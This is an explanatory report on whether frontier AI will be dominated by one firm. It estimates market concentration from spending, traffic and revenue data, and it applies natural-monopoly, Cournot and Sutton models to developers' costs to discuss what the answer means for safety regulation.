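# Whether One Firm Will Dominate Frontier AI, and Why Safety Governance Depends on the Answer

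## The frontier AI market and how concentrated it is now

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The same general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and help a teenager with homework. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), take most of the money in this business. Meta, SpaceXAI (Grok) and a group of Chinese developers that includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow them. Nobody knows whether this market will end up with one firm, a few or many. The answer matters for safety because rules and inspections that suit one kind of market can fail in another.

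### What the companies sell

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until it performs well. The developer pays for training before the first sale. Running the finished model for a customer is called inference, and it costs the developer money on every use.

Developers sell inference in two main ways. With a subscription, a person or an employer pays a flat monthly fee for an app such as ChatGPT. With an API, which lets other software use the model, the developer bills by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives July list prices ranging from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Cheaper models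 keep arriving. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October at $5, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). At that price, a thousand-word answer costs about two-thirds of a cent.

Fractions of a cent add up because most of the customers' tokens now go to agents, programs that call a model repeatedly while working through a task, rather than to people reading answers. API sales make up about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (2026).

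Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone with the hardware can run or modify these open-weight models, and customers can also buy inference from whichever hosting company is cheapest. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. 89% of American enterprises' spending on open models goes to Chinese models, and 61% goes to Moonshot's Kimi alone, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), an article on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

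### How to measure concentration

A firm's market share is its percentage of a total, such as dollars, users or website visits. A monopoly is a market with one seller. In a tight oligopoly, a few firms (here, two to five) hold nearly all sales and watch one another. A fragmented market has many developers, none of which can set terms for the rest.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual way to summarize market shares in one number. It is the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares.

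HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

One firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Published figures on AI usually name only the top two or three firms, but these are enough to put bounds on a concentration index. The sum of the named firms' squared shares gives a floor. If the unnamed firms hold r percent between them, they can add at most r², a maximum reached if one firm holds all of it. The indices below use the named firms alone unless a ceiling appears beside them.

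An HHI measures a market's concentration at one moment. Contestability is a separate property, which describes how easily a new or smaller firm could take customers from the leader. A firm with 60% of sales has little power over its customers if they could all leave next month, but it has considerable power if leaving would take them a year of work.

How concentrated the market is also depends on what is measured. Sales can be concentrated in a few firms even when more firms are able to build a model near the frontier. The inputs to AI, chiefly chips and data centres, can be more concentrated than sales or the ability to build such models. People who argue about whether "AI" is a monopoly often have different measures in mind.

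### Two investors, two leaders

The most quoted sales figures come from Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in Anthropic looking like the winner. They cover enterprise API spending, which is what businesses pay for metered use of models. The firm's annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), gives the 2023 and 2025 shares of this spending, and *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) gives the latest shares.

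| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI, named firms | HHI, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 2,693 | 3,654 |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 | 2,914 |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 | 4,092 |

(For 2024 there are Menlo's shares for OpenAI, 34%, and Anthropic, 24%, which Willison (2024) quoted. Two firms with 58% between them are too little to build an index on.)

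The ranges for 2023 and 2025 overlap, so these figures don't show whether the market became more or less concentrated over those two years, though the leader certainly changed. Concentration clearly jumped between 2025 and 2026. By September 2026, enterprise API spending was about as concentrated as it would be if two and a half equal firms shared the market, compared with roughly three and a half a year earlier.

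Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that owns a stake in OpenAI, found a different market leader. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) put OpenAI at about 56% of enterprise spending on models. That share alone contributes about 3,136 points to the HHI. They disclose the investment near the top of the article and describe the market as an "emerging oligopoly".

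Each investor's survey put its own portfolio company in front, but much of the gap probably comes from which companies they surveyed and how they weighted the answers. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue and excluded startups. For its 2025 report, Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers, including some at startups, and weighted their answers by the scale of each company's AI applications. Startups that sell coding tools buy tokens in huge quantities, and coding is Anthropic's strongest segment, with a 54% share in 2025 by Menlo's estimate. Excluding these startups therefore raises OpenAI's share.

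Both methods have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that their respondents were not a random sample. Menlo's 2025 respondents reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, and the firm converted the answers into estimated spending, which it checked against public financial figures where it could. Workload share is a rough measure of spending when prices differ this much between models. Both firms are also investors that chose whom to survey, which leaves some possibility of bias in both results.

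Revenue is a check that doesn't rely on either survey. Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's figure includes everything consumers pay for ChatGPT, so its sales to businesses must be lower than $10 billion. If the API still made up 45% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, it brought in about $7.7 billion. These revenue figures make Menlo's ordering for 2026 believable, though they can't confirm the 55%. They also fit badly with what executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected of 2026, which The Decoder reported as 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google.

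Payment records show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, can see which AI companies its American business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. These adoption rates overlap, so they can't be squared like market shares to measure concentration. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 plus 40.6, minus 56.8) must have paid both companies. Economists call this multi-homing, and it is one reason to doubt that a company with a high share today has captive customers.

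### Chatbot traffic went the other way

OpenAI started with a near-monopoly among consumers and has lost a good part of it. Similarweb, which estimates website visits, reports in *AI Search Stats 2026* that ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to generative AI sites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026. Over the same period, Gemini's share rose from under 9% to 27 or 28%, and Claude's from barely 2% to nearly 9%. Other published figures also trace back to Similarweb. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator 防冷涂的腊, gives more precise changes of 76.4% to 52.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% to 27.3% for Gemini, and 1.6% to 8.9% for Claude. The trade site PPC Land has matching figures for Gemini and for ChatGPT's later share, but they come from a column headed "one month ago", so the end date could be off by a few weeks.

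From those shares the HHI works out as follows.

- A year earlier: 76.4² + 8.9² + 1.6² = 5,919
- May 2026: 52.7² + 27.3² + 8.9² = 3,602

Even if one unnamed firm held all the remaining traffic in May, the index would reach only 3,725, so it did fall on this data. Nearly all of the fall comes from ChatGPT's squared traffic share, which dropped by about 3,060 points, while Gemini's and Claude's together rose by about 740.

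ChatGPT's monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, while visits to other chatbots grew, according to Similarweb data reported by the marketing agency Momentic. Concentration has also stopped falling for now. Momentic's concentration figures for the top three firms give an index of 3,810 in April 2026, 3,899 in July and 3,951 in October. These figures are best compared only with one another, because Momentic counts just the seven largest chatbot sites, which slightly raises every share. Over those months, Gemini's share slipped, Claude's grew, and ChatGPT's recovered a little.

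Similarweb also has an interest here, since it sells tools that track how brands appear across several chatbots, and customers would need fewer such tools if there were only one chatbot. A more serious limitation, as The Decoder pointed out, is that web visits miss API use, coding tools and apps, which bring in much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's money. It also noted that Google can steer people to Gemini from Android and its search page.

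Enterprise API spending and chatbot traffic are now about equally concentrated. The concentration index rose to about 4,070 for API spending and fell to between 3,600 and 4,000 for chatbot traffic. Both markets are tight oligopolies by ordinary standards, but Anthropic leads in API spending and OpenAI leads in chatbot traffic.

### The answer depends on the boundary

Other ways of defining the market give different shares, some of them very different. Fortune (2026) published Apptopia data on mobile chatbot apps, in which ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026 and Grok's rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Statcounter (2026) counts the clicks that chatbots send to other websites, and by that measure ChatGPT still had about 80% in early 2026. In a trade-press survey of which platform companies mainly build their agents on, OpenAI came first, Google second and Anthropic a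 distant third with 11% (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

| What counts as the market | Date | Largest share | HHI, named firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from chatbots to other sites (Statcounter) | Jan 2026 | ChatGPT, 80.5% | about 6,600 |
| Chatbot site visits, United States (Momentic) | Oct 2026 | ChatGPT, 62.9% | 4,448 |
| Enterprise API spending (Menlo Ventures) | Sept 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067 |
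| Chatbot site visits, worldwide (Momentic) | Oct 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 3,951 |
| Mobile chatbot apps (Fortune) | Jan 2026 | ChatGPT, 45.3% | 2,918 |
| Main platform for agents, 162 firms (Marshall) | Aug 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | 1,786 |

The bottom row looks like a moderately concentrated market, although a third of the answers in that survey went to firms outside the top three. The top row is close to a monopoly. The sources could all be right despite this difference.

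Shares also vary by country. Gemini narrowly leads ChatGPT in Italy. In China, DeepSeek gets 73.2% of visits to the seven sites Momentic tracks, but this means very little because those sites exclude domestic assistants, such as Doubao, that are larger there.

How concentrated the market looks also depends on whether one measures use or spending. In 2026, open-weight models were a sizeable competitive fringe by use, handling 19% of American enterprises' tokens, but they earned only 4% of those enterprises' model spending. The prices 岳 reports, $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, explain the gap almost exactly: at those prices, 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending (19 × 0.13 ≈ 2.5 for open models, against 81 × 0.70 ≈ 56.7 for closed ones).

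Google is the hardest firm to rank. It has 9% of API spending, but Pejic argues that surveys of API spending miss much of its business AI, which is sold bundled with Google Workspace and Google Cloud. Pejic concludes that Anthropic and Google will lead, with OpenAI short of capital. Kharazian, writing three weeks earlier, expected a three-way race among OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's share of paying Ramp customers had risen 2.2 points in a month to 6.3%. If informed observers can't agree on which two or three firms will remain, the market is probably still contestable, regardless of its HHI.

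Of the parties that have published market shares, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has the least stake in the result. In a July 2026 opinion on AI agents, which it defines to include chatbots, it found that there are many developers but only a handful have most of the users. It puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at over 84% of the worldwide sector. It doesn't give each firm's share in that passage, but even an equal split of 28% each would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,352.

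### Capability and inputs

Many more firms can build a good model than can sell one in quantity. The number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The number of developers on the OECD's "economic frontier", the best performance available at each price, rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. Models typically stay on that frontier for only a few months.

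Fewer than eight firms are at the very top, since a middling model can be on that frontier if it is the best of the cheap ones. But the gaps at the top have narrowed. 防冷涂的腊, citing Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, reports that by March the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between competing answers. The top four had been about 97 points apart at one stage in 2025. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 3.4%.

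Sales are an unreliable guide to who has this capability. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and announced another new model in October, and at first limited both to cybersecurity defenders and partners. A model restricted this way adds almost nothing to a developer's market share.

Concentration is highest in the inputs to AI. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, which alone gives a concentration index of 8,100. The three biggest cloud companies had 74% of their market that year. Both figures, cited by the OECD, are old, but the German think tank cep judged in a later reassessment that Nvidia's dominance had increased further. The same reassessment found more competition among AI models than cep had expected two years before. New developers keep entering the market, but they have little choice of suppliers, and high fixed costs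 may eventually force some of them out.

### Why a safety regulator needs the count

The tools a regulator can use to keep dangerous AI systems in check depend on how many firms could build one. If there is only one firm at the frontier, inspectors can concentrate on it, but they have no rival to compare it with and may come to depend on what it tells them. Three or four firms can make promises to each other and watch whether the others keep them, though a single holdout can make the agreement fail. A regulator can't realistically inspect fifty developers, so it has to look for a narrower point of control, such as chips. For most of these purposes, a firm's capability matters more than its sales. Google, with 9% of API spending, can train a hazardous model as readily as Anthropic, with 55%, and an open-weight developer with hardly any revenue can release one to everybody at once. Sales still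 matter because they indicate which firms have money for the next training run and which would lose customers by delaying a release.

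## Economies of scale, and how many firms the market can support

A frontier developer spends billions of dollars on a model before selling access to it, and can then sell the same model to every customer. This favours large firms, because a firm with twice the customers spreads the same development cost over twice the revenue. Some economists concluded early on that the market would tend towards a single supplier. But the number of firms also depends on how much customers spend and how hard the sellers compete.

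### When one firm is cheapest

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole demand at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Economists call this property of costs subadditivity. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, costs are subadditive when

C(q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing q among two or more firms. The simplest cost function with this property has a fixed cost F and a constant cost c for each unit:

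C(q) = F + cq

Two firms splitting the output of one would each have to pay F. Suppose developing models costs $10 billion a year, serving a million tokens costs $2, and customers want five quadrillion tokens a year. One firm could supply them for $20 billion, or $4 per million tokens, while two firms would need $30 billion, or $6 per million. A single firm can therefore produce at the lowest cost, but the definition doesn't imply that it will charge $4.

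With this cost function, any fixed cost F above zero makes a natural monopoly, so even a bakery would count as one because it has to buy an oven. Towns have several bakeries because ovens cost little compared with what people spend on bread, and because a bakery's cost per loaf rises once it has to truck bread across the county. For AI, it therefore matters how large F is relative to customers' spending and whether the marginal cost c stays constant as a firm grows.

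### The case for a natural monopoly, and its revision

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made the natural-monopoly argument when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. (A foundation model is a large model adaptable to many uses.) They divided a developer's costs into a large fixed cost, a further cost for each version tuned to a particular customer, and a low cost of running the result. They also saw economies of scope, meaning that one firm could make several related products more cheaply than separate firms could. Scarce chips, data and talent would make it even harder for new firms to enter. They therefore argued that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models would stay intense.

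The Brookings Institution, which published that draft, takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. It's hard to see a bias in their favour here, since Vipra and Korinek suggested regulating leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

Fourteen months later the market looked very different. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. The top model on a popular leaderboard would win only about 55% of head-to-head comparisons with the runner-up. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. They also softened their conclusion, writing that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future".

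The economies of scale persisted through those 14 months, but investors and parent companies paid the fixed cost many times over. A natural monopoly in the cost sense can have many sellers for as long as someone funds the duplication.

### Anthropic's costs

Outsiders long had to guess at F and c. The first detailed accounts appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. A company selling shares wants to look profitable, but it is also legally liable for false statements in the filing.

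Press reports of Anthropic's cost split don't quite agree. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, with $2.4 billion spent on serving customers' tokens and $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure. Those two costs total $12.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months at $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research and development spending, including salaries.

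Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share of compute that served customers at under a third. The $2.4 billion is consistent with that, at 27% of the total, and leaves about $6.5 billion for research and other uses.

Anthropic also says that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, but the ratio for the half-year was only 1.8. Shawn Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attributes the higher figure to the second quarter, while Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from an investor research site, attributes it to the third.

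| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion (by subtraction) | 1.4 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.7 |

The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic bought short-term compute to get capacity quickly. The amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the loss mainly to this compute and to $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme.

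In the first half, serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Research took 40 cents counting only computing, or about 60 cents if the $9.7 billion is the whole research budget. This is the cost structure Vipra and Korinek described, except that F recurs every year because a model stays at the frontier for only a few months. Doubling the half-year figures gives $13 billion a year for research computing, or $19.4 billion for all research.

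### How many firms can pay the fixed cost

Economists commonly use Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition to work out from F how many firms a market can support. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level where customers will buy the total. The model suits an industry that orders its computing capacity years ahead. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can reach the same outcome as in Cournot's model.

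Assume that customers spend a fixed total S on AI whatever the price, and that n identical firms produce Q between them. The price is then p = S/Q. A firm producing q earns

profit = (S/Q − c)q − F

It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when

S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

Identical firms each produce q = Q/n. Putting that in gives p(1 − 1/n) = c, so the margin on each unit is p − c = p/n. Each firm takes S/n in revenue and keeps a fraction 1/n of it, which leaves S/n² before fixed cost. New firms enter as long as S/n² is larger than F, and entry stops at

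n = √(S/F)

Pejic's figures for third-quarter revenue, $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, can serve as an illustration. Together they annualize to S = $108 billion. *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), by You and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, gives almost the same figure for August, $105 billion. With F at $19.4 billion, n = √(108/19.4), or about 2.4.

| Number of firms | Each firm's profit before F | After F of $19.4 billion |
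|---|---|---|
| 2 | $27.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 3 | $12.0 billion | −$7.4 billion |
| 4 | $6.8 billion | −$12.7 billion |
| 5 | $4.3 billion | −$15.1 billion |

The market can support two profitable firms, but if a third entered, all three would lose money. The number of firms it can support depends only on the ratio of yearly spending (S) to each firm's fixed cost (F), so tripling both would not change it. Supporting five firms would require S = 25F. Yearly spending would have to reach $485 billion at the present F, or F would have to fall to $4.3 billion at the present level of spending. A safety rule that costs every developer the same amount has the same effect as an increase in F.

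The inputs are rough, but taking the square root reduces the effect of their errors. S is too small because it leaves out Google and everyone else, and adding 50% to it raises n to 2.9. Counting only research computing in F also gives 2.9. Using figures from different periods makes n too high, because S comes from the third quarter and F from the first half, when Anthropic was spending much less. If the same share of its third-quarter compute went to research, F was already about $29 billion a year and n falls to 1.9.

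A larger worry is the assumption that total spending stays fixed. It makes the formula useless for a monopolist, because it implies that the firm could collect $108 billion for a handful of tokens. In practice, cheaper tokens have increased use so much that total spending has risen.

### Rivals choose the fixed cost

So far F has looked like a cost that firms must take as given, as a baker takes the price of an oven. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), argued that in some industries firms themselves decide how large F is. If research or advertising makes a product more attractive, firms have reason to spend more on them in a bigger market, and each has to keep up with the others. F therefore grows with the market, which may still have no room for another firm.

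A simple version of Sutton's model makes the point exactly. Suppose buyers choose whichever product gives the most quality per dollar, and that raising quality by 1% raises F by β%. Entry still stops when S/n² = F. Each firm also raises its quality until a further dollar of research would bring in just a dollar of extra profit, and this second condition works out as

2S(n − 1)²/n³ = βF

Replacing F with S/n² and simplifying leaves

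n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

S has dropped out, so the number of firms depends on how steeply costs rise with quality, not on the size of the market. If doubling quality takes four times the money (β = 2), the market supports 2.6 firms. If it takes sixteen times the money (β = 4), the market supports 3.7, because outspending a rival is then less rewarding. Five firms would need β = 6.4, or about 84 times the money for each doubling. The value of β would be hard to measure for frontier AI, because it depends on what customers will pay for a better model as well as on how much computing the improvement takes.

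The spending figures fit Sutton's theory. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's grew threefold a year. You and Bye report that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026. Market size, S, therefore grew enormously without far outgrowing compute spending. This doesn't prove Sutton's mechanism, because a company that simply spends whatever it earns would produce the same pattern, and compute spending includes the cost of serving customers.

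Anthropic has already contracted for its next increase in compute. Sacra reports that the company owes $69.8 billion under purchase and lease agreements in the twelve months after September 2026, and that substantially all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. The amount due is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Some of the new capacity will serve customers, but if even half goes to research, a rival would need about $35 billion a year to match Anthropic's research spending.

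### Why more than two firms remain

Epoch AI identified five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI), which is more than the formula allows. Either the market is shrinking to two or three firms, or the formula leaves out something important.

One common objection is that inference is expensive, unlike copying ordinary software, so the economics of natural monopoly don't apply. But c cancels out of the formula. A high cost per token raises the price and leaves the number of firms where it was. What would make room for more firms is a cost per token that increases as a firm grows. Add such a term to the cost function:

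C(q) = F + cq + dq²

Two equal firms now spend 2F + cq + dq²/2, which is cheaper than one firm whenever dq²/2 is greater than F.

Anthropic's third quarter is the best available evidence of rising costs, since the company says that its $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If it cost double, the premium was $2.5 billion for the quarter, or $10 billion a year, about half of F. Even that probably overstates what splitting the company would save, because two half-sized Anthropics would have bid for the same scarce chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described the industry as short of computing power even though the big cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

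The shortage also helps smaller developers, though, because a leader that has run out of capacity can't take everyone's customers, however good its model is.

A stronger objection is that AI products differ, whereas Cournot's model assumes that firms sell identical ones. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases come out. If a customer prefers Claude for one job and ChatGPT for another, each seller can charge more than it could if the products were perfect substitutes.

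Anthropic's accounts suggest that margins can be much higher than Cournot's model predicts. In that model, the margin over serving cost is 1/n with n firms, or 50% with two and 33% with three. If the $2.4 billion covers most of the cost of serving, Anthropic's actual margin in the first half was about 85%. If every firm kept 85 cents of each dollar, $108 billion of spending could cover the fixed costs of nearly five firms (0.85 × 108/19.4 ≈ 4.7). That is an upper limit, since more sellers would presumably push margins down. Scarce capacity may also explain part of the 85%, and that part would disappear when supply caught up. These figures can't narrow the range much beyond two to five firms.

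Economies of scope limit specialisation. A small developer may build the best model for contracts or chemistry, but a company with a strong general model can enter the same niche by adapting it.

Outside investment can also keep an unprofitable firm in the market. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts revealed by the journalist Ed Zitron. Investors kept OpenAI going, although the logic of free entry implies that a firm with such losses should leave. They have been just as generous to its rival Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. In November the company offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion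 to $63 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's buildout as a sign that money is unlikely to be the next limit on frontier computing.

Investors' money mostly delays the failure of firms the market can't support. Investors cover losses today because they expect their company to be among the survivors, and they can't all be right if the market can support only two or three firms.

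A parent company with another business may never need its AI models to pay for themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent, made $132 billion in profit on $403 billion of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). That profit would cover F almost seven times. Meta long gave its Llama models away, and Korinek and Vipra pointed out that this cost it little because it makes its money from advertising. SpaceXAI belongs to a rocket and satellite company. So three of the five developers that Epoch AI identified have a parent with other income. This is probably the best reason to expect more than two frontier developers to last, and also a reason to expect that some of them won't be independent.

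### Suppliers that are also rivals

Most of a developer's computing bill goes to the few companies that dominate chips and cloud computing. Nvidia's profits suggest that it has considerable power over prices. Its net income last fiscal year was $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, Fortune reports, a margin of 56%. Apple's margin was 27%. A shortage can temporarily produce such margins even in a competitive market, but Nvidia's customers still pay its prices despite having had a strong incentive to find alternatives.

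The independents' accounts show how much they depend on cloud companies. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft. Anthropic buys from more suppliers, but the sums are larger. Rijo reports that its commitments came to about $895.4 billion in the November amendment, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists other amounts from an earlier draft of the filing: $110 billion for Amazon's cloud, $31 billion for Microsoft's, and over $160 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic gets through Broadcom. Anthropic also has a contract with xAI, now SpaceXAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*).

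Google and SpaceXAI sell frontier models that compete directly with Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft have models of their own. Google also owns part of Anthropic, hosts it, designs many of the chips Anthropic uses, and sells Claude to cloud customers on the same platform where it offers Gemini. Google's cloud and chips together account for roughly 30% of Anthropic's commitments.

About 70% of a $630 billion group of these contracts ($441 billion) is non-cancellable, Tully reports. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can often cut back or leave with little notice, and the company had only $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, according to Sacra. If sales disappointed for a year or two, an independent developer in this position would have to find new capital or sell itself. A supplier that had spare cash and was owed a large sum would be an obvious buyer.

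A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production. Google comes closest in AI, with its own chips, data centres, models and distribution through Search and Android. An integrated firm can hurt an independent developer without refusing to deal with it. The firm can serve its own models first when computing capacity runs short, or charge the developer full price for computing while selling its own model's output at little more than cost, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze.

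It is less clear whether this would be profitable. In the Cournot example, going from three firms to two raises each survivor's profit before fixed cost from $12 billion to $27 billion a year. To gain that extra $15 billion a year, Google would give up its profit on a $121.3 billion contract and damage its own investment in Anthropic. The move would also fail if Amazon or Microsoft supplied the capacity instead, so Anthropic has good reason to buy from all three. That protection is weaker during a chip shortage, because the other suppliers may have no spare capacity.

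Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, and that total investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The owners of this compute could rent more of it to independent developers or newcomers, but several of them could just as well use it to build up their own models.

Anthropic has begun to integrate as well. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. In some cases it will buy the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, and put them in buildings that others operate. This is a new kind of expense for Anthropic, which made only $482 million of capital investments in the first half of 2026. Integration reduces its dependence on its rivals, but only developers that can raise tens of billions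 of dollars can do the same.

Vipra and Korinek's main concerns in 2023 already included downstream integration, in which a model developer expands into the products its customers build on its model. Anthropic's Claude for Legal began competing with Spellbook, a contract-review company that was paying for Anthropic's models. Sacra reports that Spellbook then moved much of its spending to OpenAI. It could switch because a second company was selling a model good enough for the job.

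## Price competition, and why low prices can leave fewer firms

When customers can leave as easily as Spellbook did, the obvious way for firms to win them over is to charge less. AI prices have fallen very fast, but this is weaker evidence that no firm will dominate than many people think, because in a market with large fixed costs, a price war can drive out all but the strongest firms.

### Price wars between identical products

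In Cournot's model, firms decide how much to produce. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms usually set prices instead. Suppose two developers sell identical models, serving a million tokens costs each of them $2, and each has enough computing capacity for every customer. If one charges $6, the other can charge $5.99 and take the whole market. The first then has a reason to charge $5.98. The undercutting stops only at $2, because a firm charging less would lose money on every sale. Two firms are enough to produce this result, and adding more wouldn't lower the price further.

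A firm's profit is (p − c)q − F, so when the price p equals the serving cost c, the firm loses its fixed cost F. If developing models costs $10 billion a year, two competing firms each lose $10 billion a year at that price, however many tokens they sell. Eventually one gives up, and the survivor can raise its price. A newcomer has good reason to stay out even then, because it would have to pay F and face another price war. Bertrand competition therefore can't last where fixed costs are large, and it tends to end with one firm.

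A market can escape this if the products differ, or if no firm has the capacity to serve everyone. DeepSeek provided an example of limited capacity in August 2026, when it raised the peak-hour price of its V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million output tokens, and of V4-Pro from $0.87 to $3.96. Even the new off-peak prices were more than double the old ones, which had been so low that people talked of a "death zone" for costlier or less capable models, according to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The company wanted customers to move their work to less congested hours, which suggests that demand at the old prices had exceeded its computing capacity. It was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may also have raised prices to satisfy investors.

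### How far prices have fallen

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The index adjusts API prices for quality, so a better model at an unchanged price counts as a price cut. The OECD measures quality with a weighted score from common benchmarks. The data come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Prices fell for every use the OECD examined, including coding and agents.

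The OECD warns that AI can become more expensive to use even as token prices fall, because agents need far more tokens per task. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Developers also compete on how many tokens a task takes. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. A buyer who compares only list prices could therefore choose the model that costs more per task.

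*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what customers pay. It uses data from two marketplaces, OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, for a fee of about 5%. The OpenRouter data cover prices from July 2023 onwards and daily token counts for 2025, while the Azure data cover each firm's daily usage from July 2023 to June 2025. The paper matches the models to Artificial Analysis scores, which combine eight benchmarks.

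OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups, and nearly half of recent tokens went to programming, so its figures don't represent the whole economy. One of the four researchers also works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft, and both companies sell access to AI models.

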